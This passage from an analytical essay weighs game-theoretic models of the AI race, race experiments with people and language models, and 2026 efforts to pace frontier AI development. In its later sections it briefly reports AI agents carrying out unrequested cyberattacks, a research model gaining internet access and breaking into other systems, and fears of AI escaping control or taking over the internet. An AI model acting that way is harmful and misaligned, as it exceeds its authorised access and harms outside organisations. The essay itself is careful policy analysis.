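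Developers may also disagree about *p*. If A believes it is 0.1 and B believes it is 0.4, A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever B does. B thinks it is in an assurance game and would pace if A did, but it will race if it knows what A believes. Even if both believe *p* is 0.4, they may race if each thinks the other believes it is 0.1. Avoiding a race therefore requires both developers to be worried and each to know that the other is.

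### Arguments over the payoffs

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach the same division with a model of two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds it first gets *F* and the other gets *S*. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. Accelerating is the dominant strategy if

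(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains, before the cost of disaster, by accelerating when its rival does not. In the invented example, that gain is 6 and the cost is 20*p*. When the cost exceeds the gain, the race becomes an assurance game, although the report's title suggests otherwise. Abraham and colleagues expect the United States and China to keep accelerating until they share a view of the danger and can check each other's conduct, but they do not estimate which game the two countries are playing.

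*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma without any such condition. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out disaster, so no level of danger could change a country's choice. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while loss of control lies in the future. Some governments may see it that way, but then the result comes from the assumption. Even on this measure, equal growth makes both countries more secure if ψ is below 1, so the race would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

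In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. They set out the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, two countries that hold back get 3 each, two racers get 2 each and a country that holds back alone gets 0. Supporters base these payoffs on the belief that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing exposes even the winner to several largely independent risks, including AIs that escape control and a war started by a rival afraid of falling behind. They also doubt that coming first would bring complete domination. In the invented example, the risks to the winner would raise *p*, and incomplete domination would lower the lone racer's payoff of 10. If that payoff were 7, the game would change at *p* = 0.15.

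They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but they allow that a country might be right to race if its opponent were certain to. They argue that no such certainty exists and that agreements or deterrence can influence what the opponent does. A player in an assurance game should reason this way, but the argument would not persuade a government already convinced that its rival will race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state may be well ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and vary the size of the leader's advantage and how bad a catastrophe would be. Both states race if the catastrophe would be mild enough, and both pause if it would be bad enough. The cases between these extremes include an assurance game and a case named Subversion, in which the leader pauses and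 the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. In Subversion, only the laggard needs to be persuaded to pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which do not show how the leaders who would decide on a pause weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

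Tan (2026) presents a more pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comparing deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so. The disaster would be equally bad either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the model has a "suicide region" in which developers deploy even though they expect a net loss. The invented example works the same way once B has decided to race. A compares 3 − 20*p* from racing with −20*p* from staying out, and the size of the disaster makes no difference. But Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, when an agreement would try to change it. The disaster also cancels out only if a second racer adds no danger. If A's joining the race raised the probability of disaster by more than 0.15, A would do better to stay out.

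In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar effect among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms increases both speed and risk, and above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. But a firm that could convincingly commit to going slower would lead its rivals to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

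### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

Real developers can watch one another and change speed as they go. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh put this at the centre of their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability grows at that speed, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

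The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold, and the risk continues even if they pause. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

Racing in this model means always going at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the threshold both advance at speed *g*, and two that are slightly above it pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

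To compare the strategies, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing risk. The outcome depends on where this number falls:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot sustain pacing |
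| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed, so when both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they get the result they prefer. The danger is to everyone else, whose losses the firms do not count.

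Between the two boundaries, the firms are again in an assurance game. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Above the upper boundary, the danger is so great that a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

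Faster safety progress, greater risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.3 everywhere above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5 the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At *g* = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and either outcome is possible. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research helps in this model because firms give up less growth when they pace behind a fast-moving threshold. But if the risk starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Patience matters only where risk grows with distance, because the greatest danger then comes late in the race.

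The starting point also matters. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying in danger for too long.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some supporters of racing dispute this because they think safety researchers need more capable models to study and to use as assistants. If they are right, pacing would also slow the threshold and so have less of an advantage. Fudenberg and Koh also do not estimate the effective hazard for real companies, so their model does not show which region those companies are in.

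### Why hidden capabilities matter

AI companies have systems they have not yet released. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor risk, until the firm deploys it after a lag *L*. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race undetected for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

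If the hazard is between the two boundaries, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Outside that range the lag makes no difference, because they can never sustain pacing below the lower boundary and always can above the upper one. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and constant risk above the threshold, the longest workable lag is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns the assurance game back into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

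Firms could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, could track a company's work from the inside.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals can make a disaster more likely. In that model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards, so they can learn only how close the race is from a rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up if others can see it doing so. A real disclosure could have both effects, since it might reveal whether a company was keeping to an agreed speed and how close its rivals were. An inspector who reported only on speed might avoid some of the harm.

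Transparency can backfire even when firms do react. Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled firms that can stop but never restart, each suspecting that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With faster detection, a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop. At moderate trust, this can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each would rather stop second. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

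## Tests in 2026: race experiments and the attempt to slow frontier AI

Researchers can use formal models to work out which payoffs lead to a race, but they have to assume how the racers will respond to danger and to one another. In 2026, researchers observed how people, and then language models, behaved in a small artificial race. In the same months, the companies building the most capable AI began to discuss slowing its development.

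### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was in front at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

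After the race ended, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished behind kept their earnings from the rounds, no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

In a race of exactly nine rounds, the rules give the first player these expected earnings:

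| First player | Second player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the lowest setting, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so they have no collective action problem. At the higher settings, the two who always choose Unsafe do much worse. But even at the 90 percent setting, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, with only a one-in-ten chance of losing it.

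Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60. They found no significant difference, which is not very surprising given how little a player loses by choosing Unsafe once. People chose Unsafe frequently at every setting. The players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

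The finding in the paper's title came from exploring the data afterwards, which raises the risk that it is due to chance. The clearest effect was imitation. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind is less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.048) and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis excludes each player's first move.

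The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is well behind has little to lose by taking more risk. A trailing AI company would have no such protection from a catastrophe caused by its own system, and everyone else would be exposed to it too.

The experiment tests how people respond to a rival when recklessness endangers only themselves, not whether they would endanger everyone, which is the main worry about AI. Every participant played against a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher pay.

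### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races of up to five companies. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still react quite differently to the level of risk, a rival's last move or being behind. Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play, although in the theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues more teams usually means less safety.

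Some of this behaviour may not have been strategic. Pham and colleagues first tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions about its rules, the state of play and the payoffs. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoff of a choice. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two actions, could change how they played even though the game was the same. Hendrycks's warnings concern agents capable enough to run companies and command weapons, and the behaviour of models that lose track of the score in a nine-round game is weak evidence about how such agents would act.

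### The call to slow down

The real-world attempt at coordination began in June, when Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The statement also says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but does not call for an immediate one.

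The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a vice-president for AI safety at Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because each developer needs to know that the others are worried too.

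However, developers' statements alone cannot show whether they will race. Even a developer that has decided to race does better if its rival slows down, so it has good reason to say it favors caution.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

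Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as METR's, get the same sort of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.
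2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This is a sensible start because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains by cheating on a pact if it can hide new capabilities for long enough.

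Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported the ability to slow down, according to a comment by the Google researcher Stephanie Chan alongside *Pacing the Frontier*. Within days, the leaders of several fierce rivals were on record as wanting roughly the same thing. People in an assurance game would say this, but so would someone planning to cheat, for the reason above.

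### The antitrust problem

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want triple damages and an injunction.

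*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

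The case complicates the trap argument, because some traps benefit people outside them. Price competition is a prisoner's dilemma for sellers, who would all earn more at high prices but can each gain by undercutting the others. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in that dilemma because customers benefit. An agreement to improve AI more slowly could harm customers in the same way, unless it prevents a greater harm. The fish farmers' pact helps everyone who uses the lake, but a pact among competitors can also be a cartel. A court may struggle to tell a beneficial pact from a cartel when the harm the pact is meant to prevent has not happened yet.

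Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors. Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

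The companies may not need an exemption for everything. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But pacing requires companies to agree to hold back products, which is much harder to defend than sharing test methods.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu summarises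 the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord includes some monitoring but, unlike the arrangements that Ostrom found to last, no penalties, and it contains no commitment to slow down.

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a limit on the pace of development set by Congress have not made an agreement with each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could take over the work of improving itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole.

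### Who gains from a slower race

Critics of the proposal suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should police itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout complains that the industry is asking for immunity from collusion laws, its own regulator and a bar on state AI laws.

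Amodei gave these critics some evidence by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But his position on state laws in his November proposal is evidence against their view. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

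Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on its design. If every company slowed down in proportion, the leader would stay in front and newcomers would need longer to catch up. A ceiling on capability that rose with progress in safety would hold back only the companies near it, so the others could close the gap, as they do under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Expensive audits could still burden small companies more than large ones. Evidence of self-interest is a reason to let someone other than the leaders write the rule, but it does not show that the danger is invented, because a company can gain from a rule that the public needs.

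### China and open models

A pact among American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors. China also produces the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American models by some months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once its developer has released it.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is longer than that lead. An American slowdown of that length would let Chinese companies overtake American ones unless the Chinese companies also slowed down, either by agreement or for lack of chips. He wants to seek cooperation on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America has ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But if the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to win the race, it may be less willing to discuss ending the race.

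The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it would not show either country how fast the other was developing AI.

### What companies did alone

OpenAI slowed down by itself twice in 2026, which competitors in the simplest version of the trap cannot risk doing. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It describes this second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier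 AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses are evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible, but they do not show that a company would give up its place in the race. Both were short, and OpenAI had its own reasons to act, since a model that breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Basu reports that on September 29, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI launched a wide range of products for more independent AI. The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The trap argument predicts this kind of neglect, but the report alone does not show that fear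 of rivals caused it.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei describes such steps as part of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition sometimes rewards the values that Alexander expected it to destroy. This is most likely for inexpensive practices that recruits can see. It is less likely for holding back a more capable model, because doing so is expensive and outsiders may never learn that the model existed.

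Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this pushes its rivals to run faster in both races. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

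In November, about two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic announced its next models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast" at that pace, so the release does not prove that Anthropic went back on its word. But rivals cannot tell from releases alone whether Anthropic has slowed down, and they need to know that before they can safely do the same.
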